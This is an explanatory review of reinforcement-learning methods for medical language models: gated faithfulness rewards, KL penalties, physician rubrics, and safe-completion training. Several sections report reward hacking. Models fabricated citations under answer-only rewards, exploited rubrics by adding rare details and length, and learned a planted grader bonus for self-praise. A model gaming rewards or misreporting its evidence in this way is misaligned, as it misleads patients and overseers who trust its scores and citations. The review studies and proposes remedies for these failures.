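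The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward of 1. After this training, Llama 3.1 refused 75% of the altered test problems, up from almost none, and 70% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the altered problems. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points. In one version of Qwen2.5, it fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics. That version also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. This is good only if it still answered factual questions that do have answers, which the comparison didn't test because all its answerable questions were mathematics.

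### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that RL that rewards only the final answer makes models state more falsehoods as they reason. It attributes this to noisy updates, to the randomness a model needs to discover better answers, which also lets in false statements, and to training that can settle on a poor way of reasoning. It proposes giving feedback on the factuality of each step. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a similar method that splits the reasoning into single facts and checks them against reference knowledge. The method reduced the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, by 20.3%, while results in science and mathematics stayed strong.

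In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers at Meta report that reasoning models also hallucinated substantially more than other models when writing long answers. Rewarding only an automatic factuality score, such as FActScore, made answers less detailed or less relevant, so the researchers rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together. This lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests and made answers 23% more detailed.

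These findings seem to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that telling a model to reason step by step often reduced its medical hallucinations. But a prompt only lets the model work through a case before answering, without changing its parameters. RL does change them, and if the reward covers only the final answer, training can make false statements in the reasoning more likely. The choice of measure also matters, because a model may name the right disease more often while inventing more of its reasons, which improves its exam score but increases the number of false claims.

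### MedAgent-R1

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured both in one medical model. The model is a retrieval agent, meaning that it chooses what to look up. It reasons about what information is needed, then searches clinical guidelines and drug information, a database of medical relationships, or summaries of published studies. It can repeat this up to eight times. It then writes a short evidence summary, in which every claim must cite a numbered search result, and gives its answer.

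The base model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For SFT, GPT-4o planned what to look up for each exam question and a larger Qwen model carried out the plan. Of the 50,000 resulting examples, the researchers kept the 38,000 that had a correct answer and claims that mostly followed from the search results. They then applied GRPO to 12,000 other questions, with eight attempts at each.

When the reward covered only the final answer, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The researchers called a claim in the evidence summary fabricated if it cited nothing or if none of the results it cited supported it, even if the claim happened to be true.

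One example concerns a man with newly diagnosed diabetes and an earlier heart attack. The model trained this way correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, which earned it the full reward. But it had looked up only one guideline, which supported one of its three claims. It wrote from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular disease.

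| | SFT only | RL, answer only | RL, gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fabricated claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Agreement with physicians' lists of key evidence (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Safety score on HealthBench | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |
| Correct answers with irrelevant search results | 61.3% | 69.4% | 58.5% |

For the last row, the researchers swapped the search results for ones about other questions. The answer-only model lost just five points, so it had evidently been answering mostly from memory and citing sources it had barely used.

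### How the gate works

The remedy makes credit for a correct answer conditional on the evidence:

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]+0.2\,r_{\text{valid}}+0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}+0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- $\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]$ is the gate. It is 1 if the explanation passes the faithfulness check and 0 if it fails, which cancels the credit for a correct answer.
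- $r_{\text{faith}}$ comes from an entailment model, a small language model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Each claim gets the highest probability among the results it cites, or 0 if it cites none. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average. If even one doesn't, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5.
- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query.
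- $r_{\text{concise}}$ is minus the number of searches divided by eight. It discourages the model from collecting so many documents that one of them is bound to support each claim.

Suppose the model recommends the right drugs for the man with diabetes after three relevant searches. Two of its claims score 0.95 and 0.90. The third gives the 38% figure for all major cardiovascular events and cites the trial report, which contradicts it, so it scores 0.10. The check fails and the correct answer earns nothing:

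$$R=0+0.2(1)+0.5(-0.5)+0.1(-3/8)\approx-0.09$$

If the model corrects that claim and the claim then scores 0.91, the average is 0.92 and the total reward is 1.62. A wrong answer with the same well-supported claims would get 0.62. Training therefore favors a wrong answer with well-supported claims over a right one with a single unsupported claim. This ordering is defensible because a doctor who checks the citations has a better chance of catching the error. Without the gate, the right answer with the unsupported claim would get 0.91, more than the wrong answer's 0.62. When the researchers removed only the gate, 12.8% of claims were fabricated.

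With the full reward, the fabrication rate fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, no lower than with the answer-only reward. The model's summaries also covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, which suggests that it did not pass the gate simply by claiming very little. For comparison, GPT-4o with the same search tools got 84.3% of answers right and fabricated 8.8% of its claims. These fabrication rates are per claim, so they understate how often a reader would find a fabrication in an answer. If errors were independent, about 13% of the full-reward model's three-claim answers would contain at least one fabrication, compared with 68% for the answer-only model.

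The safety result comes from 1,000 conversations in HealthBench, a health dataset with scoring criteria from physicians. The gated model scored 13.2 points higher than the answer-only model, which was barely safer than the model after SFT. Chen, Zhang and Cai used their own scoring method and let the models search, which produced far higher scores than the official test does (70 for GPT-4o, compared with about 32 officially). The difference between two versions of one model under the same conditions is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

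The main result held in a 14-billion-parameter model, where fabrication rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with the answer-only reward and fell to 4.3% with the gate. Much larger models remain untested. In a check on 200 examples, the entailment model missed about one in six unsupported claims, and it can't detect missing warnings or misleading emphasis.

The fabrication figures come from a benchmark of 800 exam questions that the team assembled, with answers graded automatically by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two physicians checked 300 of the claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91%. They judged 29.9% of the answer-only model's claims and 5.2% of the gated model's to be unsupported, almost the same as the automatic rates. This is odd, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, which should have raised the physicians' rates. The test with irrelevant search results is also puzzling.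 The researchers say they ran it on the 800 questions, yet the accuracies they give for normal conditions match those from the four full exam sets to two decimal places. They plan to release the raw judgements, which could explain these results.

That test also suggests that relying on sources has a practical drawback when the sources are poor. With irrelevant documents, the gated model got only 58.5% of answers right, 11 percentage points fewer than the answer-only model.

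### Keeping the model close to where it started

Another remedy changes the KL penalty instead of the reward. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a KL penalty raised the mathematics score from 41% to 61%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 49% to 35% and the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 to 21 percentage points.

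The researchers blame giving every token in an answer equal credit, which reinforces faulty steps in correct answers and suppresses sound steps in wrong ones. To separate these effects, they trained one version only by rewarding the better answers and another only by penalizing the worse ones. Penalizing did more harm, lowering the TruthfulQA score to 31%, while rewarding lowered it to 38%.

An ordinary KL penalty prevented most of this damage but held the mathematics score to 51%. It becomes very large when the trained model favors a token that the starting model considered almost impossible, which is sometimes what a new way of solving a problem requires. Li and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a mixture of itself and the starting model. For each token the penalty uses

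$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad \alpha=0.8$$

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the ordinary log ratio is 6.8. The modified ratio is 0.22 and can't exceed 0.223 however far the probability rises. The penalty still strongly discourages pushing a token's probability towards zero. With this change, the model scored 60% in mathematics and 46.5% on TruthfulQA, with a calibration gap of 13 points. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

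That is a good compromise for mathematics. None of the tests was medical, though, and the cap protects a confidently stated invention, such as a wrong trial result, as much as a useful new line of reasoning. The experiments still give reason for concern about medical training. Mao and colleagues trained their calculation model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and no KL penalty. The same combination cut the TruthfulQA score of Li and colleagues' smaller model from 49% to 31%. Mao and colleagues tested their model on calculations and mathematics, where such damage wouldn't show.

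Chen, Zhang and Cai used a KL penalty for MedAgent-R1, but its weight was a fortieth of that in Li and colleagues' experiments. A stronger penalty might have limited the rise in fabrication under the answer-only reward. It probably would not have lowered the rate to 4.7%, because it would have kept the model close to a reference model that already fabricated 16.5% of its claims.

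## Physicians' scoring criteria as a training reward

When a parent types "My baby has a fever" into a chatbot, there is no answer key, and the right advice depends on the baby's age and other symptoms, which the parent left out. A good reply asks about them, says early on when the baby needs a doctor, and is short enough for a worried person to read. A reward for correct final answers can't capture these qualities. A reward based on people's preferences can, but it also favors length and a confident tone.

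In 2025 developers began to use rubrics for such questions. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one question, such as whether the answer includes a question about the baby's age. An automatic grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns these decisions into a score. Physicians can give a vital warning more points than a minor one, whereas FactTune's score counted every claim equally.

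### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known collection of medical rubrics, as a test in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, some with members of the public and some with clinicians, and the model must write the next reply. The conversations include emergencies, questions that lack essential context, and tasks such as writing a clinical note. A subset of 1,000 difficult conversations is called HealthBench Hard. Over 11 months, 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, which contains 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

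Criteria for things a reply should do carry positive points, and criteria for faults carry negative points. The score is the total for all criteria that the reply meets, divided by the highest total it could have reached. Here is an invented rubric for the pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic that is safe in pregnancy | +10 | Yes |
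| Asks about drug allergies | +7 | No |
| Says when to seek urgent care | +5 | Yes |
| Presents the diagnosis as certain without an examination | −8 | Yes |

The reply gets 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 22, a score of 0.32. Other formulas give the same reply a different score. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, uses a reward that always lies between 0 and 1. With $w_i$ for the points and $a_i$ equal to 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, it is

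$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}=\frac{7+8}{30}=0.5$$

The choice between these formulas usually makes no difference with GRPO, because for any one question they only shift and rescale the same point total, and GRPO cancels both effects when it compares answers within a group. The choice does matter if developers raise negative scores to zero, as in the standard training reward that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. A reply that only presents the diagnosis as certain would then get 0, the same as an empty reply. Baichuan's formula gives the overconfident reply 0 and the empty reply 8/30, so training can still steer the model away from the worse reply.

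### From a test to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues showed how to train on such lists in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The grader scores each of the model's answers against that question's rubric, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards. They compared two ways of scoring. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program adds up the points. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole list and gives one overall score. Their medical data came mostly from exam-style questions, so the study wasn't a test of everyday medical advice.

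Baichuan applied rubrics to medical conversations when training Baichuan-M2 (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly with simulated patients. In a comparison in *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it scored 60.1 out of 100 on HealthBench and 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, while OpenAI's o3 scored 59.8 and 31.6. Qwen3-32B, a general model of Baichuan-M2's size, scored only 46.1 and 12.0. Baichuan-M2 and Qwen3-32B differed in more than their rewards, so rubrics may not explain the whole gap.

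Baichuan's researchers later reported that the model had learned to exploit its rubrics. Once it met the common criteria, it tried to earn the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which made hallucination more likely. It also wrote long answers and used defensive templates. In *Baichuan-M3*, they attribute this to having written the rubrics from the question alone. Each question's rubric therefore never changed, so the model could learn what it would contain.

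### Reusing physicians' work

Writing a rubric for every training question takes a lot of expert time. Two projects in 2026 tried to generalize physicians' criteria so that they would also fit new questions.

Lyu and colleagues started with 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently picked the better answer. They all agreed on only 55% of the pairs, so the researchers used the majority's choice. GPT-5.1 then drafted scoring criteria based on that choice, one physician revised them and a second checked the result. The researchers sorted the finished criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and worked with physicians to condense recurring ones into 119 principles. For a serious question that needs a physical examination, for example, the answer should state its limits and avoid a definite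 diagnosis. GPT-5.1 then used the matching principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions.

The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2 per question. That time had to cover three comparisons, a revision and a check, so the physicians can't have spent long on most of the criteria.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on several versions of the rubrics. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

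| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Physicians' revisions | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| From the 119 principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| From the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

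GPT-5.1's draft rubrics produced most of the improvement on HealthBench Hard. The drafts relied on physicians' choices between answers, but revising them added less than two points on that benchmark. The revisions raised the overall HealthBench score by more and slightly lowered the safety score. Adding questions also helped, which suggests that additional physician time may be better spent on new kinds of questions than on revising existing rubrics.

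Lyu and colleagues say that reasoning scores changed little, with rises of 0 to 7 points in the table, compared with 15 to 22 points for HealthBench Hard and for safety. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 5 points in reasoning and 18 on HealthBench Hard. The training seems mostly to have improved how the models used what they had already learned, much as Med-PaLM's 40 examples had. Training was also short, as scores typically stopped improving within about 20 steps.

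In the second project, *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed existing criteria from the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, such as notes and test results. They grouped criteria with similar meanings and reduced the groups to 29 general criteria. One of these forbids inventing clinical information that the user didn't report. For each question, a language model rates how relevant every criterion is, and only the relevant ones count, about 11 on average. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 on health-data conversations with this selection and 0.05 when all 29 criteria applied to every question.

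The model scored 0.32 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question and 0.28 with a single instruction to follow the user's request. In one example of the improvement, a user asked for a clinical note about a child whose pediatrician had diagnosed an ear infection. Before training, a larger model added signs that nobody had reported, including a bulging eardrum. After training, it wrote a short note with only the facts it had been given. The average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364, so training on rubrics doesn't have to produce long answers, though one of the 29 criteria here penalized length.

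Yang and colleagues contrast their two experts, who needed several weeks, with HealthBench's 262 physicians. The comparison understates the expert work their method depends on, because the 29 criteria are condensed from what those physicians wrote. Fields without such a benchmark, including most areas of law, would first have to pay for one.

### OpenAI's physician reviews

OpenAI has a much larger review programme. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that its network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 example answers. The physicians point out where an answer misses important context, sounds too confident or should have told someone to see a doctor.

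According to OpenAI, this feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions" and becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure answers. The article doesn't say whether the rubrics or ratings serve as a reward in RL, or whether the reviewed answers serve as examples in SFT. They plausibly do, but OpenAI could also use them only to find faults and choose between versions of a model. That would still shape ChatGPT, but it would optimize the model against the rubrics much less strongly than training on them directly.

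### Higher scores, worse answers

Most of the gains so far are in rubric scores, which the training rewarded. Three studies in 2026 tested whether the answers also improved by other measures.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) compares a weak and a strong grader. The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-generated rubrics, one graded by GPT-4o-mini and the other by the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies then marked the answers against the same rubrics. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

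GPT-4o-mini's scores rose throughout training, but the panel's soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The true shares of wrongly credited criteria are probably higher, since a criterion wasn't counted if even one panel model accepted it.

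The errors were of three kinds, each responsible for about a third of the cases:

- The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An answer might give a drug's dose but not how long to take it.
- The answer never made the required point, and the grader inferred it from the context.
- The answer covered a related idea or the general topic, and the grader accepted that in place of the specific claim.

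The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other, but the mix of types was similar for both. The mix also barely changed during training, so the model was exploiting the same kinds of mistakes more often rather than finding new ones.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. When the panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the answer from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. When it judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

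Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were the cause. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or avoiding a fault. HealthBench has a milder imbalance of the same kind, at 76% and 23%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%.

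In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) studied what happens when a grader has a known weakness. Real graders have many weaknesses at once, so the researchers deliberately added one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gave it a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. They used the same grading model without the bonus as the reference.

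Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Adding a bonus for self-praise resulted in a score of 36.1, lower than before training. Bonuses for certain words or for phrases of blessing reduced the gain from training less, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2. A bonus for a particular format had no effect on health questions, apparently because the model rarely produced that format by chance and so did not learn to use it.

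In the six runs where the model exploited the bonus, it started between step 68 and step 478. It began exploiting it sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training was already reinforcing those answers. This matters for medicine, where good advice often includes a disclaimer or a list of possible diagnoses. However, six runs is a small sample, and a bonus this large is probably a much bigger flaw than most graders have.

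### Adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September, looks at how the points are combined. It trains Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on machine-generated medical rubrics and measures their coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's own criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

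The trained model wrote answers four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. When two other language models compared answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

This is because the points are added together, so meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. An easy reminder to give a baby fluids may earn as many points as the harder task of correctly deciding whether the baby needs a doctor. The researchers checked this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed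 when they reworded an answer. Adding an unnecessary, high-risk test did not lower it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, puts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$R=\frac{W_1g_1+W_2g_2+\dots+W_Kg_K}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, and $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets every requirement in group $k$ and avoids all its faults, and 0 otherwise. The weight $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of the group's points. In the Lyme disease example, one group could contain the safe antibiotic and the question about allergies, for a total of 17 points. The other could contain the advice on urgent care and the penalty for false certainty, for a total of 13. The reply fails both groups and scores 0 out of 30. If it had asked about allergies, it would have scored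 17. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points regardless of what else the answer contains.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
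| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Adding points seems to be part of the problem, because grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost none. Nearly two thirds of the loss remained even with ProRubric, and much of that could be because rubrics leave out important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, though, and its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's.

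Simple overall scoring, which had already appeared in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did as well as ProRubric here, though ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science questions. The best appropriateness score in the study, 66.3, came from ordinary SFT on example answers supplied with the rubrics. SFT also raised the HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1, slightly more than ProRubric did, but it lowered the MedQA score from 65.2% to 59.5%, a drop ProRubric avoided. A developer who mainly cares about advice to patients should probably try fine-tuning on good example answers before using any of these rewards.

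### Other repairs

The most obvious fix is to use a stronger grader. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medical answers, but the stronger grader is much more expensive to run.

Stopping training early takes fewer resources, if one knows when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. As long as this gap shrinks, the model is learning to write as it would with the rubric. In all four of their main runs, two in medicine and two in science, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score. The weak grader's scores kept rising, so they could not show when to stop. This method needs no other grader, but it has only been shown to track rubric scores and would not reveal a fault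 that the rubric leaves out.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, increasing the KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either.

Baichuan's answer is to change the rubric during training. *Baichuan-M3* keeps a core set of criteria for each question and adds others in response to what the model does wrong:

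1. Researchers collect answers that score well but have a hidden fault.
2. A language model looks for a pattern in these answers and drafts a criterion against it.
3. Human experts check the draft, partly to make sure that the model couldn't easily exploit it in a new way.
4. The criterion comes into use only if many current answers violate it, and it retires once almost none do.

If the model starts adding rare diagnoses to every answer, for example, a new criterion can penalize that. This helps with faults that developers didn't foresee, and it makes good use of experts, who check drafts instead of writing rubrics from scratch. But someone still has to recognize that a high-scoring answer is bad. A fault could also return after developers retire its criterion, so they would need to keep measuring it.

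Baichuan's new model scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, almost ten points more than its predecessor. We can't tell from this gain how well the changing rubrics work, because the company also added a reward for factual accuracy and reorganized the training. A higher HealthBench score is also weak evidence against reward hacking, since a model can raise its score by giving worse answers. A better test would be to train one model with fixed rubrics and another with changing ones, then have physicians compare the answers without seeing either set of rubrics.

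### Training and testing on the same benchmark

Several teams have trained on one part of HealthBench and tested on the rest. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, used 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. Their method rewards one kind of criterion at a time, such as completeness and then accuracy, so that easy points for one can't offset failures in another. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762 when the training reward added all the points together.

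Testing a model on conversations held out of training shows whether it has learned something that carries over to new ones or has only memorized answers. For example, when Lyu and colleagues used SFT to train a model on GPT-5.1's answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on the other 2,000.

Training may teach the model a way of scoring points that carries over to the unseen conversations. Their criteria come from the same project and also reward answers for including more, so a habit of mentioning every possible diagnosis would raise scores there too. The 4-billion-parameter model trained by Lan and colleagues scored 0.716, well above the 0.598 that Lyu and colleagues list for o3. Such a small model is unlikely to give better health advice than o3. A more lenient grader and practice with HealthBench's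 style of criteria could each explain some of the difference. Either way, one can't fairly rank a model trained on HealthBench against models that weren't.

The test by Yang and colleagues has a less obvious overlap. They kept some health-data conversations out of training, but they grouped about as many criteria as one would expect from all 477 conversations in that part of HealthBench. The general criteria were therefore probably based in part on the rubrics for the test conversations. Their results on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own safety and effectiveness criteria, are better evidence. Their method also did better there than the other rewards they tried.

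Testing on a separate benchmark isn't enough if it is scored in a similar way to the training reward. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained on HealthBench, yet in both studies HealthBench scores rose while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Those judges were language models, which could share a bias against long answers that patients or physicians don't have. Physicians could settle this by comparing a few hundred pairs of answers without a rubric.

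## From refusing dangerous questions to answering them safely

Rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes, but a fuller answer to some questions is more dangerous. Developers first handled such questions by training models to refuse them. They collected harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, and paired each with a short apology for the model to imitate through SFT. In the RL stage, the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused or complied, so every request had to count as either safe or unsafe.

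Refusal works well enough for questions about bombs, but in medicine and law the same question can come from people with very different needs. A nurse may ask what dose of a painkiller is lethal because a patient has swallowed too many tablets, while someone else may ask because they are thinking of suicide. A question about how to behave in a police interview may come from an innocent suspect, a guilty one or a law student. The model usually has only the text to tell them apart. Training it to refuse fails the nurse and the innocent suspect, but a model trained to comply may help someone to die.

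Refusal training also makes a model sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. Although the information was equally dangerous in both cases, the model refused one request and answered the other in full, apparently because only one sounded threatening.

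### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues work at OpenAI, which used their alternative, safe-completion training, for GPT-5 in August 2025. The aim is for the model to help as much as the company's safety policy allows. The SFT examples come from a reasoning model:

1. Researchers add the relevant part of the policy to a request and tell the model to consult it. The model reasons about the request and answers.
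2. A second model, which also has the policy, checks the answers, and the researchers discard the unsafe ones.
3. The final training example contains the original request without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the answer. A model trained on many of these learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

OpenAI had already trained o1 and o3 this way, but with only two options, to comply or refuse, whereas the new examples have three. The model answers harmless requests fully, gives general guidance without practical detail on restricted topics, and refuses when it can't safely help at all. When it refuses, it gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. In one example, a user asks whether he could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in his bag. The model declines to advise him, but tells him this is illegal in most places and can have serious consequences.

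In the RL stage, two reward models read the request and the final answer. One gives a safety score $s$ from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for none, with values in between for minor violations. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

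$$r=h\cdot s$$

The score depends on the answer because the potential harm also depends on it, and the model no longer has to infer who is asking. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The old policy called for refusing any request that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act meaningfully easier, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should still refuse, even if the request is only for general information.

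This approach should suit many legal questions. A suspect who asks about a police interview needs to know about his rights to silence and to a lawyer, whether or not he is guilty. But helping him invent an alibi would be wrong, no matter how respectable his request sounds.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how many tablets of a common painkiller would kill an adult and gives no reason. The scores below are invented.

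| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in one sentence | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Withholds the number, warns that an overdose can be fatal even if the person feels well at first, says to call emergency services or a poison line if anyone has taken too many, asks whether the user is safe and gives a crisis line | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| States the number | 1 | 0 | 0 |

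Refusal training would have favored the refusal if developers had labelled this request unsafe, and the number if they had labelled it safe. It would probably not have favored the partial answer in either case.

Because the formula multiplies the scores, high helpfulness can't make up for a severe safety violation. If the formula added them, stating the number would score 1.0, almost as high as the refusal's 1.1. High helpfulness can still make up for a slight violation. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 would beat the partial answer in the table, so which answer scores higher can depend heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline cases.

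The partial answer also gives the nurse less than she asked for, although it directs her to a poison line that can advise on her patient.

### Fewer severe failures

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed from each other only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5, which differed in many ways. A reasoning model graded the answers.

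In both pairs, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on these requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the matched pair, safety on malicious requests stayed about the same, while the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can go from 1 to 2 just by adding some safety information to a bare refusal.

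The unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. On the larger set of requests, severe failures also fell as a share of all answers, so the shift there was not just a result of mild failures becoming more common. In the matched pair, safe-completion training slightly increased unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mild, which would fit a reward that lets helpfulness outweigh a slight violation.

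Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grader. In the matched pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

These results provide little direct evidence about medicine or law. The 9,000 requests concerned illegal activity, sexual content, hate and sensitive information. There was no category for self-harm or medical advice, and the researchers did not choose the reviewers for clinical or legal expertise.

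### Users in a mental health crisis

Refusing to answer a suicidal user can do harm, because it may end the conversation when the user needs to hear where to get help. Refusal training is even less useful for delusions. A user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts isn't asking for anything forbidden, and the main danger is that the model will agree with him.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for users in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated answers from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior, which it used both to teach the model and to measure it. The article doesn't specify how the training used the clinicians' work, so readers can't tell the effect of their example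 answers from the effect of any reward.

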